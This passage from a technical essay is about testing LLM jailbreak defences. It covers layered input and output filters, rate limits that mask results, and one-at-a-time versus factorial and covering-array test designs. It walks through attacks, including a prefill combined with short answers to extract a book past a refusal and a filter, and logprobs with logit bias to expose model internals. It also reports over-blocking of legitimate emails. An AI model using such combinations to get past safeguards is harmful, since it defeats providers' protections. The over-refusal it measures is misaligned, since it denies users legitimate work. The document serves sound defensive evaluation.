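The text filter appeared perfect against jailbreaks only because its patterns matched the few prompts tested. On a wider set of 60 attack prompts, it blocked 20% of the jailbreaks, and 5% after a model reworded them. Across all categories, it blocked 10% of the original prompts and 2% of the reworded ones.

Maiorano also put the full set of defences in front of a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The block rates were again 10% and 2%, so the model's own safety training, or alignment, added nothing measurable to the text filter. But this is very weak evidence about the training, because an answer counted as blocked only if it contained the filter's stock phrase, "cannot help with that", or came back as an error code. Gemini could have refused many of the other prompts in its own words without changing the score.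 Maiorano didn't run Gemini without the filter, and rightly avoids concluding that alignment is weak in general.

### Combining filters at several stages

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested real filters on real models. They started with 19 published attacks and 15 defences at three stages: filtering the request, rewriting it and filtering the answer. They chose five of the attacks that worked well on undefended models and ran them on 100 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful on a request if any attempt within a fixed query budget got through.

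The table shows some of the results. Reductions in attack success are averaged over the five attacks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The last column uses ordinary questions and three other models. It shows the relative change in how often a judge preferred the tested model's answers over a reference model's.

| Defence | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
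| Safety reminder in the prompt | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| Two input filters | 82.3% | −7.0% |
| Two output filters | 83.7% | −7.4% |
| Reminder and two output filters | 83.7% | −9.2% |
| Two input and two output filters | 94.6% | −7.8% |
| Two input filters, reminder, three output filters | 97.4% | −9.2% |

The largest combination also worked on two newer models, cutting attack success by an average of 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It wrongly rejected about 8% of harmless test prompts on each, while the undefended models rejected none. The averages count stopping the weakest attack as much as stopping the strongest, although success rates on the undefended GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 2% to 74%. None of the attacks was designed to get past these filters, so the figures are probably too favourable.

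Combining filters works well only if they miss different requests. One attack succeeded on all 100 requests against the undefended Vicuna. The input filters alone cut this to 19, and the output filters alone cut it to 56. If their misses had been independent, the two together would have let through about 11 requests, but they let through 20, because most requests that got past the input filters also got past the output filters. The combination helped more against another attack, where one stage alone left 48 successes, the other left 11, and the two together left 4.

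Adding the reminder to the output filters left the average attack success rate unchanged, but the rates for individual attacks moved in both directions. With the reminder, one attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 11% to 2%, while another's on Vicuna rose from 4% to 10%. Rewriting a request changes the answer that the output filter has to check. With only 100 requests per attack, some of these shifts may be due to chance.

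### When one layer hides another

Masking occurs when one layer of defence stops a test from showing whether another layer works. In the first run of Maiorano's 60-prompt test, the server with usage limits and the one with all defences blocked 98–100% of the attacks. The test program had sent its requests in quick succession, and the rate limit rejected nearly everything after the first few. When Maiorano added a pause of 0.3 seconds between requests, as an attacker could, the server with only usage limits blocked 0% and the fully defended one blocked 10%, the text filter's rate.

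This effect is still present in the earlier table of weaknesses. The server with usage limits shows no jailbreaks or leaks of sensitive data, although nothing on it was designed to stop them. The rate limit cut off the scanner's requests before these weaknesses could appear. If the provider later raised the limit for paying customers, the leaks would return even though nothing labelled as a defence against them had changed.

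A model's own refusals can hide the effect of filters in the same way. In Luo and Han's pilot runs, attacks on the most advanced commercial models hardly ever succeeded, which left almost nothing for the filters to stop. This is one reason they used weaker models. Maiorano's test of Gemini had the opposite problem, because the text filter handled some prompts before the model could respond to them.

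A provider can avoid much of this by recording each layer's decision separately. It can run the output filter on answers to requests that the input filter would have rejected, and turn off the rate limit during the test. Outside testers usually see only the final result. Their testing may also trigger stricter filters, which, as Luo and Han point out, providers can apply to accounts that repeatedly break the rules. A defence could then look stronger late in a test than it would to an attacker with a new account.

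## What changing one component at a time shows and misses

When Maiorano added a pause between requests, nearly all the blocking disappeared. Nothing else in the test had changed, so the pause had to be the cause. A one-at-a-time sweep applies the same reasoning to a whole interface. The tester changes one component, repeats the attack, and restores that component before changing the next.

### The procedure and its cost

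The tester lists the components that users can vary or that the provider might change, and chooses the settings to test for each. The baseline configuration uses one of these settings for each component, usually the provider's default or the setting from the defence's original test. The tester attacks the defence in the baseline configuration, then changes one component, runs the same attack with the same budgets and records the difference in results. The tester then returns that component to its baseline setting before changing the next one.

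If component i has v(i) settings, the baseline already covers one of them, so the whole sweep takes

1 + Σ (v(i) − 1)

configurations. Suppose a provider wants to vary prefill (off or on), the system prompt (the provider's or the attacker's), the reasoning (in full or summarised), logprobs (none, 5 or 20) and temperature (0, 0.5, 1 or 2). The sweep takes 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 9 configurations, while running every combination would take 96. A sixth component with two settings would raise these numbers to 10 and 192.

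Testing even nine configurations can be a lot of work when each requires collecting thousands of answers and training a student model. Libon and colleagues varied only prefill, which they chose because the rest of the original experiment could stay the same. Giving the attacker logprobs would have required changing the student's training so that it learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. An attacker who receives logprobs but ignores them gains nothing, so a tester sometimes has to change the attack along with the component, and the measured difference then reflects both changes.

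It's also worth rerunning the baseline at the end, in case the provider has changed the model or its filters during testing. If the two baseline results differ, some of the differences seen in the other tests may not come from the component changes.

### Why testers use it

When a single change makes a defence fail, the tester knows which component to look at. If Libon and colleagues had given the attacker a prefill, logprobs and a higher temperature at once, a provider wouldn't know which one to remove.

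One failure refutes a claim that a defence works in every configuration, so the tester can stop at the first failure. A sweep that stops early for other reasons is still useful, because each run makes a complete comparison with the baseline. In *Experiments*, a lecture for an MIT course on systems engineering, Frey describes a maker of farming equipment that planned large blocks of experiments and left more than half of them unfinished. Staff blamed unforeseen changes and pressure on resources, or had found a good enough solution by the third run.

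People also notice mistakes more easily when only one thing changes. Frey reports an experiment in which 54 people, nearly all of them working engineers, used a computer simulation to improve a design. The simulation contained a flaw they hadn't been told about. Fourteen of the 27 who changed one factor at a time noticed it, compared with one of the 27 who followed a plan that changed several factors between runs. An engineer who changes one thing has some idea of what should happen, so an unexpected result is easier to notice. Errors of this kind are also common in tests of language models. In Gringras's study, for example, the scoring program read the word "I" as an answer letter.

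### A change that helped and then hurt

The main weakness of the method is that it measures each change only with the other components at their baseline settings. A small experiment in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The model acts as an email agent that reads a message containing a link and decides, without asking anyone, whether to proceed with the link or block it. The benchmark has 1,000 phishing emails with real malicious links and 1,000 legitimate emails, all with text written by a language model. Recall is the percentage of phishing emails that the agent blocks, and the temperature is 0.

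Litvak varied the wording of the system prompt and the user prompt independently, making each either neutral or security-oriented. The user prompt contains the email and the question about it. In the benchmark's security-first wording, for example, the system prompt tells the model to err on the side of caution, and the user prompt asks it to evaluate whether the email could be a phishing attempt. The table shows the recall of Gemini 3 Flash in all four configurations.

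| | Neutral user prompt | Security user prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral system prompt | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| Security system prompt | 98.5% | 85.7% |

A tester who starts from the neutral baseline and changes one prompt at a time sees three of these numbers. Security wording adds 14.6 points in the user prompt and 45.7 in the system prompt. But when the system prompt already has security wording, adding it to the user prompt subtracts 12.8 points, so 143 of every 1,000 phishing emails would get through instead of 15. The tester would not see this drop and could easily recommend both changes, because each helps on its own.

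If the two effects simply added up, recall with both changes would be

52.8 + 14.6 + 45.7 = 113.1%

The measured value is 85.7%. The difference of −27.4 points is the interaction, the part of the result that the two separate effects don't explain. It also equals the difference between the user prompt's two effects: −12.8 − 14.6 = −27.4.

The main effect of a component is its average effect over the settings of the other components. This is 32.0 points for the system prompt (the average of 45.7 and 18.3) and 0.9 points for the user prompt (the average of 14.6 and −12.8). Litvak notes that the system prompt's main effect is about 35.6 times as large and suggests that it matters more. It probably does, but the ratio is misleading because the user prompt moved recall by more than 12 points in both rows of the table. Its main effect is close to zero only because the two movements were in opposite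 directions and nearly cancel. A tester who looked only at main effects might drop the user prompt from later tests.

Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same reversal. The user prompt added 26.0 points with the neutral system prompt and subtracted 4.7 points with the security system prompt, an interaction of −30.7 points.

Litvak reports only recall for these four configurations, not how many legitimate emails the agent blocked in each. That could matter because an agent that blocks every email has a recall of 100%. Averaged over all 11 models in the benchmark, the security-first prompts stopped 93% of phishing emails but also blocked 57% of legitimate ones. Recall was lower when the model was asked to evaluate each email, but the agent may also have blocked fewer legitimate ones.

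### Why a ceiling can't explain the reversal

The predicted recall of 113.1% was impossible because recall can't exceed 100%, but this ceiling doesn't fully explain the interaction. The security system prompt had left the user prompt almost no room to improve recall, which could shrink the user prompt's gain to zero but couldn't turn it into a loss.

The same point holds on any other scale that keeps higher recall higher. The user prompt raises recall from 52.8% to 67.4% with the neutral system prompt and lowers it from 98.5% to 85.7% with the security one, so the two effects keep their signs. A common alternative scale is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0 and 100% and has no ceiling. On that scale, the effects are +0.61 and −2.39, respectively.

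Interactions without a change of sign are less robust because they can depend on the scale used to measure them. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time at the baseline, 2% with a longer conversation, 10% with a prefill and 20% with both. The longer conversation adds 1 percentage point without the prefill and 10 with it, which is a large interaction. But it doubles the success rate both times, so there is no interaction when the effect is measured as a ratio. A tester who reports an interaction should therefore name the scale, though the provider still has to deal with a 20% success rate either way.

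### How the baseline changes the answer

With two components and two settings each, a sweep always skips one configuration, the one that differs from the baseline in both components. Starting from each of the four configurations in Litvak's experiment gives these results:

| Baseline (system prompt, user prompt) | Lowest recall in the sweep | Recall in the skipped configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, neutral | 52.8% | 85.7% |
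| Neutral, security | 52.8% | 98.5% |
| Security, neutral | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| Security, security | 67.4% | 52.8% |

Someone who started a one-at-a-time sweep from the two security prompts, perhaps because a company had deployed them, would report a worst-case recall of 67.4% when the true figure is 52.8%. The neutral user prompt would also look like an improvement, because recall rises from 85.7% to 98.5% when it replaces the security user prompt. But with a neutral system prompt, the same replacement lowers recall by 14.6 points.

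The model and the attack are also part of the baseline, and can interact with a component in the same way. One of Litvak's prompts told the agent to rely primarily on whether the link's domain matched the sender's. Compared with a minimal prompt, and averaged over the 11 models, it raised recall on ordinary phishing emails from 54.9% to 84.6%. On 73 phishing emails whose attacker had registered a domain and used it for both the sender and the link, the same prompt lowered recall from 81.2% to 43.1%. Litvak then added a line allowing the agent to block an email even if the domains matched. The share of legitimate emails blocked rose by 2.6 percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 65.0 on Claude Haiku 4.5. A sweep with one model and one kind of phishing email would have produced a clear result for each prompt, but that result could easily have been wrong for another model or attacker.

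### When a sweep locates the worst case

If effects add up, a sweep contains everything needed to find the worst configuration. Let d(i) be the change in robustness R when component i alone moves to a given setting. Then for any configuration

R = R(baseline) + Σ d(i)

and the lowest value comes from giving every component the setting with its lowest d(i). Suppose a defence stops 90% of attacks at the baseline, 80% with a prefill and 75% at a high temperature. The lowest measured value is 75%, but the predicted worst case is 90 − 10 − 15 = 65%. So even when the method works perfectly, the lowest number in the results is not the worst case. The tester has to add up the harmful changes, and would do well to spend one more run on the configuration that combines them.

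The tester can find the configuration with the lowest R even if the effects don't strictly add. It's enough that each component has a setting that is worst whatever the others are. Moving the components one by one to those settings would then never raise R, whatever the starting configuration, so the final configuration must have the lowest R. The sizes of the effects can vary, and the extra run measures the result. The argument fails if an effect changes sign. Starting from the two security prompts, the worst single settings are a neutral system prompt and a security user prompt, but together they give 67.4%, which isn't the minimum.

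The smallest case in which a sweep misses a failure completely has two components with two settings each:

| | B off | B on |
|---|---|---|
| A off | 95% | 95% |
| A on | 95% | 5% |

The sweep runs the three configurations with 95% and reports that neither component matters.

A layered defence can pass every test that changes one component and still fail when two change together. Suppose a provider trains a model to refuse requests to recite a certain book, and an output filter blocks any answer with more than 50 consecutive words from it. A prefill containing the first line gets past the refusal, but the model then writes out a long passage and the filter blocks it. Limiting answers to 40 words keeps them below the filter's threshold, but without a prefill the model still refuses. An attacker who uses both can prefill the text so far, collect the next 40 words and repeat until the book is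 finished.

Logprobs and logit bias came close to this pattern when they were used together to expose the width of OpenAI's models, although logit bias alone could also expose it at a higher cost. In an older case, engineers at the bearing manufacturer SKF tested a new heat treatment and a different fit between the balls and the outer ring. The standard bearings had a relative life of 18. One change raised it to 21 and the other to 23, so adding the gains predicts 26. Both changes together raised it to 106, but people had made such bearings for decades without finding the combination.

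### The old dispute over single questions

Statisticians have argued for a century about changing one component at a time. In 1926 John Russell, director of the Rothamsted agricultural research station in England, wrote of field experiments that "only one question should be asked at a time". *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926), by Russell's statistician, took the opposite view in the same journal. J. I. (1936), reviewing Fisher's later book *The Design of Experiments*, summed up his position as the view that a well-planned experiment addressing several questions together gives better answers than experiments addressing one question each.

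Fisher's alternative was the factorial design, which runs combinations of settings. It reveals interactions and needs fewer runs for the same precision. With three components at two settings each, the full design has eight runs. Each component takes each of its settings in four runs, so all eight runs contribute to every main effect. If σ is the random error of one run, the error of a main effect is σ/√2. A one-at-a-time sweep has four runs but estimates each effect from only two of them, with an error of √2σ, twice as large. To match the factorial design's precision, the tester would have to run each of the four configurations four times, for a total of 16 runs.

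Most statisticians sided with Fisher. Frey quotes a 1994 textbook by Logothetis and Wynn that lists the "final demise" of the one-at-a-time method among the century's great advances in experimentation. But Frey also quotes two dissents that apply fairly well to someone attacking a defence.

Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage objected in 1947 that a factorial design uses observations on regions that may be of no interest. They were writing about experiments that look for a maximum, and thought an efficient plan should adapt after each result. A tester looking for the worst configuration has the same problem, but with a minimum. Precise main effects are of limited use for that search, as the user prompt's 0.9 points showed. The statistician George Box raised a related difficulty in *Integration of Techniques in Process Development*, suggesting that engineers accept statistics only grudgingly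 because a plan fixed in advance takes away flexibility they know they need.

In 1973, Cuthbert Daniel defended scientists who change one factor at a time because they can react to each result quickly. He added that if they had learned a good deal this way, their effects must be at least three or four times the random error of a trial. With 100 attack prompts and a success rate near 50%, the random error is 5 percentage points, so the effects would have to be 15 to 20 points or more. A single comparison with 100 prompts could not reliably detect an effect as small as the prefill's 5 points.

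Frey studied a version of the method that follows Friedman and Savage's advice. After each change, the experimenter keeps the new setting if the result improves and otherwise returns to the old one. For someone testing a defence, the result improves when the attack succeeds more often. This version takes as many runs as an ordinary sweep, but it tests later changes together with the harmful settings already found.

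Frey and colleagues simulated this using 66 data sets from published experiments, mostly in engineering, that had tried every combination. They compared it with a designed array, which tests a balanced selection of the combinations in about as many runs. The table shows the average percentage of the possible improvement each method achieved, first with no random error and then with random error as large as the factors' effects.

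| Strength of interactions | Adaptive, no error | Array, no error | Adaptive, large error | Array, large error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 99 | 69 | 75 |
| Moderate | 96 | 90 | 64 | 70 |
| Strong | 86 | 67 | 56 | 50 |
| Dominant | 80 | 39 | 59 | 35 |

The adaptive method did better when the random error was small or the interactions were strong, which is surprising because it has a reputation for failing when there are interactions. It can't estimate an interaction, but it often benefits from one by accident. The result is encouraging for testers, but it describes average performance, and the systems had at most six factors and included no language models. An array of this size is also a weak comparison when interactions dominate. Achieving 80% of the possible improvement still means sometimes missing the best configuration, which is a problem for a provider that wants to claim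 robustness everywhere.

In Litvak's results, the order of the changes can determine whether the tester finds the lowest recall. With the two security prompts, recall starts at 85.7%. If the tester changes the system prompt first, recall falls to 67.4%, so the change stays. Changing the user prompt then lowers it to 52.8%, the true minimum. If the tester changes the user prompt first, recall rises to 98.5%, so the tester reverses the change. Changing the system prompt then gives 67.4%, and the procedure stops there. A second pass through the components would find the minimum.

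The two changes that are harmless separately but defeat the defence together need a different remedy. Turning on A makes no difference, so under the rule the tester turns it off again, and the failure stays hidden. If the tester instead keeps the more permissive setting whenever there's a tie, A will still be on when B is tested.

### Turning every optional feature on

Taking that rule further, the tester could begin with every feature on. The argument for doing so relies on an ideal attacker, meaning one who always uses the most effective strategy that the interface and the budgets allow. Such an attacker can ignore any optional feature. Someone whose API offers prefill can still send requests without it, so every strategy that worked before the provider added prefill still works afterwards. If interface profile G offers everything that profile F does and possibly more, then

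R(G) ≤ R(F)

for the ideal attacker. One test with every feature on therefore gives a lower bound on R for every smaller profile. If the defence holds there, it also holds against the pairs and triples of features that a sweep would skip. In the example of the book, this test would reveal the failure straight away.

The permissive profile has to let the attacker choose the settings for each request, such as temperature 2 for one and 0 for the next. A test that fixes the temperature at 2 and prefills every answer covers only one configuration, which may be a bad one for the attack. Letting the attacker choose reduces the number of profiles to test, but much of the work remains because the attacker has to search through the settings.

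The argument doesn't apply to processing that the provider imposes on everyone. An attacker can't ignore an output filter or a summary of the reasoning, and such a step may make another defence stronger or weaker. Some of these steps are invisible to users. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showing that the API silently added fake tool definitions to the system prompt in some sessions. If the provider may switch two compulsory steps on or off, the tester needs four permissive tests, one for each combination.

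Some features also exclude one another, as logprobs and reasoning do on GPT-6 Luna, so no single profile can enable every feature. An attacker can still use logprobs in some requests and reasoning in others, and the test attacker should be able to do the same. If the attack program can use only one combination of features per run, the tester has to run it once for each compatible set to which no other feature can be added.

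The most serious problem is that no test attacker is ideal, as the original test of antidistillation sampling showed. An attack program that uses every available feature may do worse than one that uses none, because a high temperature can turn the answers into nonsense and a badly written prefill can lower their quality. Trying out features also uses up queries. Measured robustness can therefore rise when the provider adds a feature, so a defence that does well in the permissive profile may still fail in a profile with fewer features.

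When testers add an option to an interface, they can carry forward the strategies that worked without it. If an attack program succeeds 30% of the time without prefill and only 20% with it, the score for the profile that offers prefill should be at least 30%, since the attacker could have left the prefill out. This keeps the results consistent with one another, but it doesn't help with strategies that nobody has tried.

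When the defence fails with everything on, the tester can look for the cause by running the sweep in reverse, removing one feature at a time. In the book example, removing either the prefill or the length limit restores the protection, so the attack needs both. But if a prefill and a high temperature can each break a defence alone, the reverse sweep misses both, because removing one leaves the other. A sweep upwards from the most restrictive profile would find them. With five on/off features, the two sweeps together cover 12 of the 32 possible configurations.

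Adding each feature on its own to the restrictive profile and removing each on its own from the permissive one can still leave the cause of a failure unknown. Suppose a defence fails when features A and B are both on, or when C and D are both on. Adding any single feature to the restrictive profile does no harm. Removing any single feature from the permissive profile leaves one of the pairs intact, so the attack still works. The tester knows that the defence fails with everything on, but has to test the features in pairs to find out which combinations are responsible.

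## Covering combinations when their number multiplies

A one-at-a-time sweep needs few tests because it skips nearly every combination. For example, an API might have eight components. Six have two settings each: prefill (off or on), the system prompt (the provider's or the attacker's), the conversation history (genuine or edited by the attacker), the answer limit (default or very short), logit bias (off or on) and the provider's output filter (on, or off for some trusted customers). The other two have three settings each: temperature (1, 0 or 2) and logprobs (none, 5 or 20). The baseline uses the first setting listed for each component.

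This API has 2⁶ × 3² = 576 combinations, and the sweep takes 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 of them. A count of pairs of settings, such as "prefill on, 20 logprobs", gives a better idea of what the sweep leaves out. Two components with two settings each have four such pairs, and there are 15 ways to choose two of the six. The whole API has

15 × 4 + 12 × 6 + 1 × 9 = 141

pairs. The sweep covers 98 of them, or 70%. The other 43 are all the pairs in which both components leave the baseline, and the sweep covers none of those. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, compared 295,624 sets of tests on eight open-source projects. They found that the share of such combinations a set covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults.

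### Running every combination

A full factorial design runs every combination of the chosen settings. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, May 2026) did this for benchmark scores. It tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen, Mistral and Yi) on five benchmarks, with four prompt templates, three decoding settings (greedy, and sampling at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7), three numbers of worked examples in the prompt (zero, three and five), and two scoring methods. One method extracts an answer from the model's text, and the other picks the answer option with the highest logprob.

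That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 configurations per model and benchmark, but only 48 are valid because the logprob method is defined only for greedy decoding. The CrowS-Pairs benchmark allows only logprob scoring, so it has 12 valid configurations. Testing three models on CrowS-Pairs and four benchmarks with 48 configurations each gives 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 results.

To measure how much the configuration matters, Li and colleagues take two models and count the configurations in which each one scores higher, N₊ and N₋. The rank-flip rate is

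min(N₊, N₋) / N

where N is the number of configurations. It is 0 if one model never scores higher than the other, and 0.5 if they lead equally often without ties. The table shows the highest rate among the three pairs of models, and how many of the six possible orderings of the three models occurred.

| Benchmark | Configurations | Highest rank-flip rate | Orderings that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
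| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.479 | 5 |
| BBQ | 48 | 0.438 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 0.354 | 5 |
| XSTest | 48 | 0.292 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 0.250 | 3 |

On XSTest, which here measures needless refusals, all six orderings of the models occurred, so anyone could make a particular model come first by choosing the configuration.

The measure counts every reversal equally, however small. With about 295 questions per benchmark, a lead of one question, or 0.3 points, can reverse the order, so some of the reversals may be close to ties. Part of the TruthfulQA figure also comes from the two scoring methods, which measure slightly different things. With logprob scoring alone, the order never changed, and with written answers alone, the highest reversal rate was 0.361.

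A full design lets the tester check afterwards what a smaller test would have found, because the results for every subset of the configurations are already there. Li and colleagues could leave out the results at temperature 0.7 and see that XSTest then had five orderings instead of six. A sweep of the same grid that changed one setting at a time would have had nine configurations and could not have shown this.

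Whether a full design is practical depends on how many calls and how much training each configuration needs. For a model trained to refuse, sending 100 harmful requests to each of the example API's 576 configurations produces 57,600 answers. That is fewer than the 70,080 that Larsen collected from four small models, so testing only some of the configurations would be hard to justify. But for a distillation defence, with 5,231 prompts per configuration, the full design requires about 3 million calls and training 576 student models.

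### Running a fraction, and what gets confused

A fractional factorial design runs a carefully chosen part of the full one. Suppose a tester wants to vary prefill, short answers and logit bias, and can afford four of the eight combinations. A standard plan codes "off" as −1 and "on" as +1, runs all four combinations of prefill and short answers, and sets logit bias to the product of the two codes. The success rates here are invented:

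| Prefill | Short answers | Logit bias | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 10% |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 10% |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 10% |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 50% |

Suppose the attack needs prefill and short answers together, and logit bias has no effect. Attack success still averages 30% in the two runs with logit bias and 10% in the two without, so logit bias appears to add 20 points. Prefill and short answers each appear to add 20 points too. The provider might withdraw logit bias and find that the attack works as well as before.

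Statisticians call this aliasing. The column for logit bias is identical to the column for the interaction between prefill and short answers, so no analysis of these four runs can separate the two effects. More runs reduce the aliasing. The usual eight-run plan for four components aliases each component's main effect only with the interaction of the other three, but it still aliases two-component interactions with one another.

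People who use fractional designs accept this because they assume that interactions among three or more components are rare or small, which is often reasonable for a factory process. But these designs estimate average effects, which are of limited use when searching for one bad configuration.

### Repeating the sweep from many baselines

The Morris method, which the statistician Max Morris published in 1991, still changes one component at a time, but from many starting points. The tester picks a random configuration and changes its components one by one, leaving each change in place, until every component has changed. The tester then repeats the process from another random configuration. Each pass through the example API's eight components takes nine runs, so the usual 5 to 15 passes would take 45 to 135 runs.

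Each component then has several measured effects, each taken with the other components at different settings. A large spread among these effects suggests an interaction or, for a component with more than two settings, a nonlinear effect. Their mean measures how much the component matters overall, but effects with opposite signs cancel. In Litvak's phishing test, the user prompt's effects averaged only 0.9 points for this reason. A later version of the method averages the absolute values, which would give 13.7 points and show that the user prompt matters.

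The method would therefore have caught the reversal that a single sweep missed. But it picks its starting points at random, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular pair of settings will be tested together.

### Covering every pair

A covering array is a list of configurations in which every combination of settings of any t components appears at least once. When t = 2, testers call it a pairwise array. Covering arrays aren't designed to estimate the effects of those settings.

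With four on/off components, five runs are enough:

0000, 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110

Each digit represents one component, with 1 for "on". The first two digits are 00, 01, 10, 11 and 11, so all four pairs of settings appear. The same holds for any other two digits, so the array covers all 24 pairs. A one-at-a-time sweep (0000, 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001) also takes five runs but covers only 18 of them, because no run has two components on.

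The number of runs needed to cover all pairs grows very slowly as components are added. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the known formula for on/off components, by which N runs can cover all pairs of up to C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) components, where ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Four runs are enough for three components, five for four and six for ten. *Better Safe Than Sorry! Automated Identification of Functionality-Breaking Security-Configuration Rules* (Stöckle, Sammereier and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for finding which of 507 Windows 10 security rules would break a company's software. The tool covered all pairs of rules in 20 runs, and the minimum by the formula is 13.

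The example API needs at least nine runs, because temperature and logprobs alone have nine combinations. Nine are also enough:

| Run | Temperature | Logprobs | Prefill | System prompt | History | Answer limit | Logit bias | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | off | provider's | genuine | default | off | on |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | off | provider's | edited | short | off | off |
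| 3 | 1 | 20 | on | attacker's | genuine | default | on | on |
| 4 | 0 | none | off | attacker's | genuine | short | on | off |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | on | attacker's | edited | default | off | off |
| 6 | 0 | 20 | on | provider's | edited | short | on | on |
| 7 | 2 | none | on | provider's | edited | default | on | off |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | on | attacker's | genuine | short | on | on |
| 9 | 2 | 20 | off | attacker's | edited | short | off | off |

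These nine runs cover all 141 pairs, while the sweep's 11 runs cover 98. Even nine configurations drawn at random would cover about 119 on average.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Failures in a covering array are harder to diagnose because a failing run changes several components at once. Suppose 0111 fails in the five-run array and the other four runs pass. The second, third and fourth components are all on in 0111, but any two of them are also on together in a passing run, so no such pair can be the whole cause. If a single pair of settings is the cause, it must be the first component off together with one of the others on. Running 0100 and, if that passes, 0010 is enough to tell which.

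In the nine-run array, every run after the first changes four to six components. Suppose the attack in the earlier book example needs only a prefill and either short answers or a missing filter. All 11 runs of the one-at-a-time sweep pass, because none changes two components. In the array, runs 5, 6, 7 and 8 fail.

All four failing runs have prefill on, but so does run 3, which passes. To find out what else the attack needs, the tester can take run 6 and return its six changed components to the baseline one by one. If the attack still works, the tester leaves that component at the baseline. Otherwise, the tester restores the changed setting. After six runs, only prefill and short answers remain. The same procedure on run 5 leaves prefill and the missing filter. The procedure also works when a run has two separate causes of failure, since it removes one and then isolates the other.

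A locating array avoids follow-up runs. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023) explains that every pair of settings in such an array appears in a different set of runs, so the pattern of failures identifies the pair. For four on/off components, a locating array takes seven runs instead of five. The extra runs could be worthwhile when each run takes days but many can run in parallel, as with training student models. If results are noisy, the tester can require the sets to differ by several runs, so that one wrong result doesn't identify the wrong pair.

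The pattern is reliable only if there are no more faulty pairs than the array allows for. Most arrays allow for one, but the book example has two. Designing an array for two is much harder. Dougherty and colleagues count more than a trillion comparisons just to check one array for 20 components with three settings each. For most API tests, a covering array with follow-up runs is probably simpler.

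### Forbidden combinations and masked runs

Suppose the API rejects requests that combine logit bias with logprobs, much as OpenAI limited that pair in 2024. Runs 3, 6 and 8 would then return errors. Deleting those runs would also remove every other pair that appears only in them, so the tester has to build a new array that leaves out the banned pair.

The ban on combining logit bias with logprobs reduces the valid combinations from 576 to 384, but the smallest pairwise array grows from nine runs to ten. Logit bias has to be tested at each of the three temperatures, which takes three runs without logprobs. One more run must use neither feature. The settings of 5 and 20 logprobs still need three runs each, one per temperature, so the total is 3 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 10.

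Serra and colleagues note that finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard when there are many bans, meaning that no known method solves all large cases quickly. Bans can also imply others. If an API offers feature A only with feature B, and B only with feature C, then nobody can use A without C, although no rule mentions that pair. Software can find these implied bans for eight components, but it needs a correct list of the stated ones. An API that silently ignores a parameter instead of returning an error causes more trouble, because the tester records a pair as covered when the run never used it.

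A valid run can also fail to test some of its pairs. Suppose a temperature of 2 turns the model's answers into nonsense, so every attack fails in runs 7, 8 and 9. Prefill without logprobs, probably the most common way to use prefill, appears only in run 7. The array includes that pair, but the temperature masks the result. The same happens to seven other pairs that don't involve a temperature of 2. The one-at-a-time sweep covers six of these eight pairs, which is a good reason to run both the sweep and the array.

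### Do a few components cause most failures?

Pairwise testing finds every failure that two settings cause together, apart from masked ones, but it can miss failures that need three or more. Its value depends on how many settings a typical failure needs. Most of the evidence on this comes from ordinary software, and Richard Kuhn and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, produced much of it.

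Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. A single condition triggered 67% of the failures, and one or two conditions triggered 93%. They also reviewed earlier studies. Of 342 recalls of medical devices with software, 109 had enough detail to analyse, and testing all pairs of conditions would have detected 97% of the faults in those 109. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions caused more than 70% of the failures, and no failure required more than six.

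NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite studies in which pairwise testing, which covers only combinations of two factors, could identify anywhere from 50% to 97% of faults.

Bug reports include only the failures that somebody noticed. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, avoided this problem by testing every configuration of JHipster, a program that generates web applications. It took 4,376 hours of computing time. Of the 26,256 configurations, 35.7% failed, and six faults explained 99.1% of the failures. Five of the faults needed two features and one needed four. Because they knew all six, they could check how many each cheaper method would have found:

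| Method | Configurations | Faults found, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own test set | 12 | 0 |
| As many features on, then off, as possible | 2 | 0.7 on average |
| One feature off at a time | 34 | 2.4 on average |
| One feature on at a time | 34 | 3.1 on average |
| Random choice | 41 | 4.5 on average |
| Pairwise array | 41 | 5 |
| Three-way array | 126 | 6 |

The three-way array found the four-feature fault by luck, since it doesn't guarantee covering every combination of four features. Random choice did nearly as well as the pairwise array, but most of these faults were easy to hit. The rarest fault, which needed the MongoDB database and social login, affected 128 configurations, or 0.5% of the total. A random set of 41 would include one of those only about 18% of the time, while a pairwise array always includes one.

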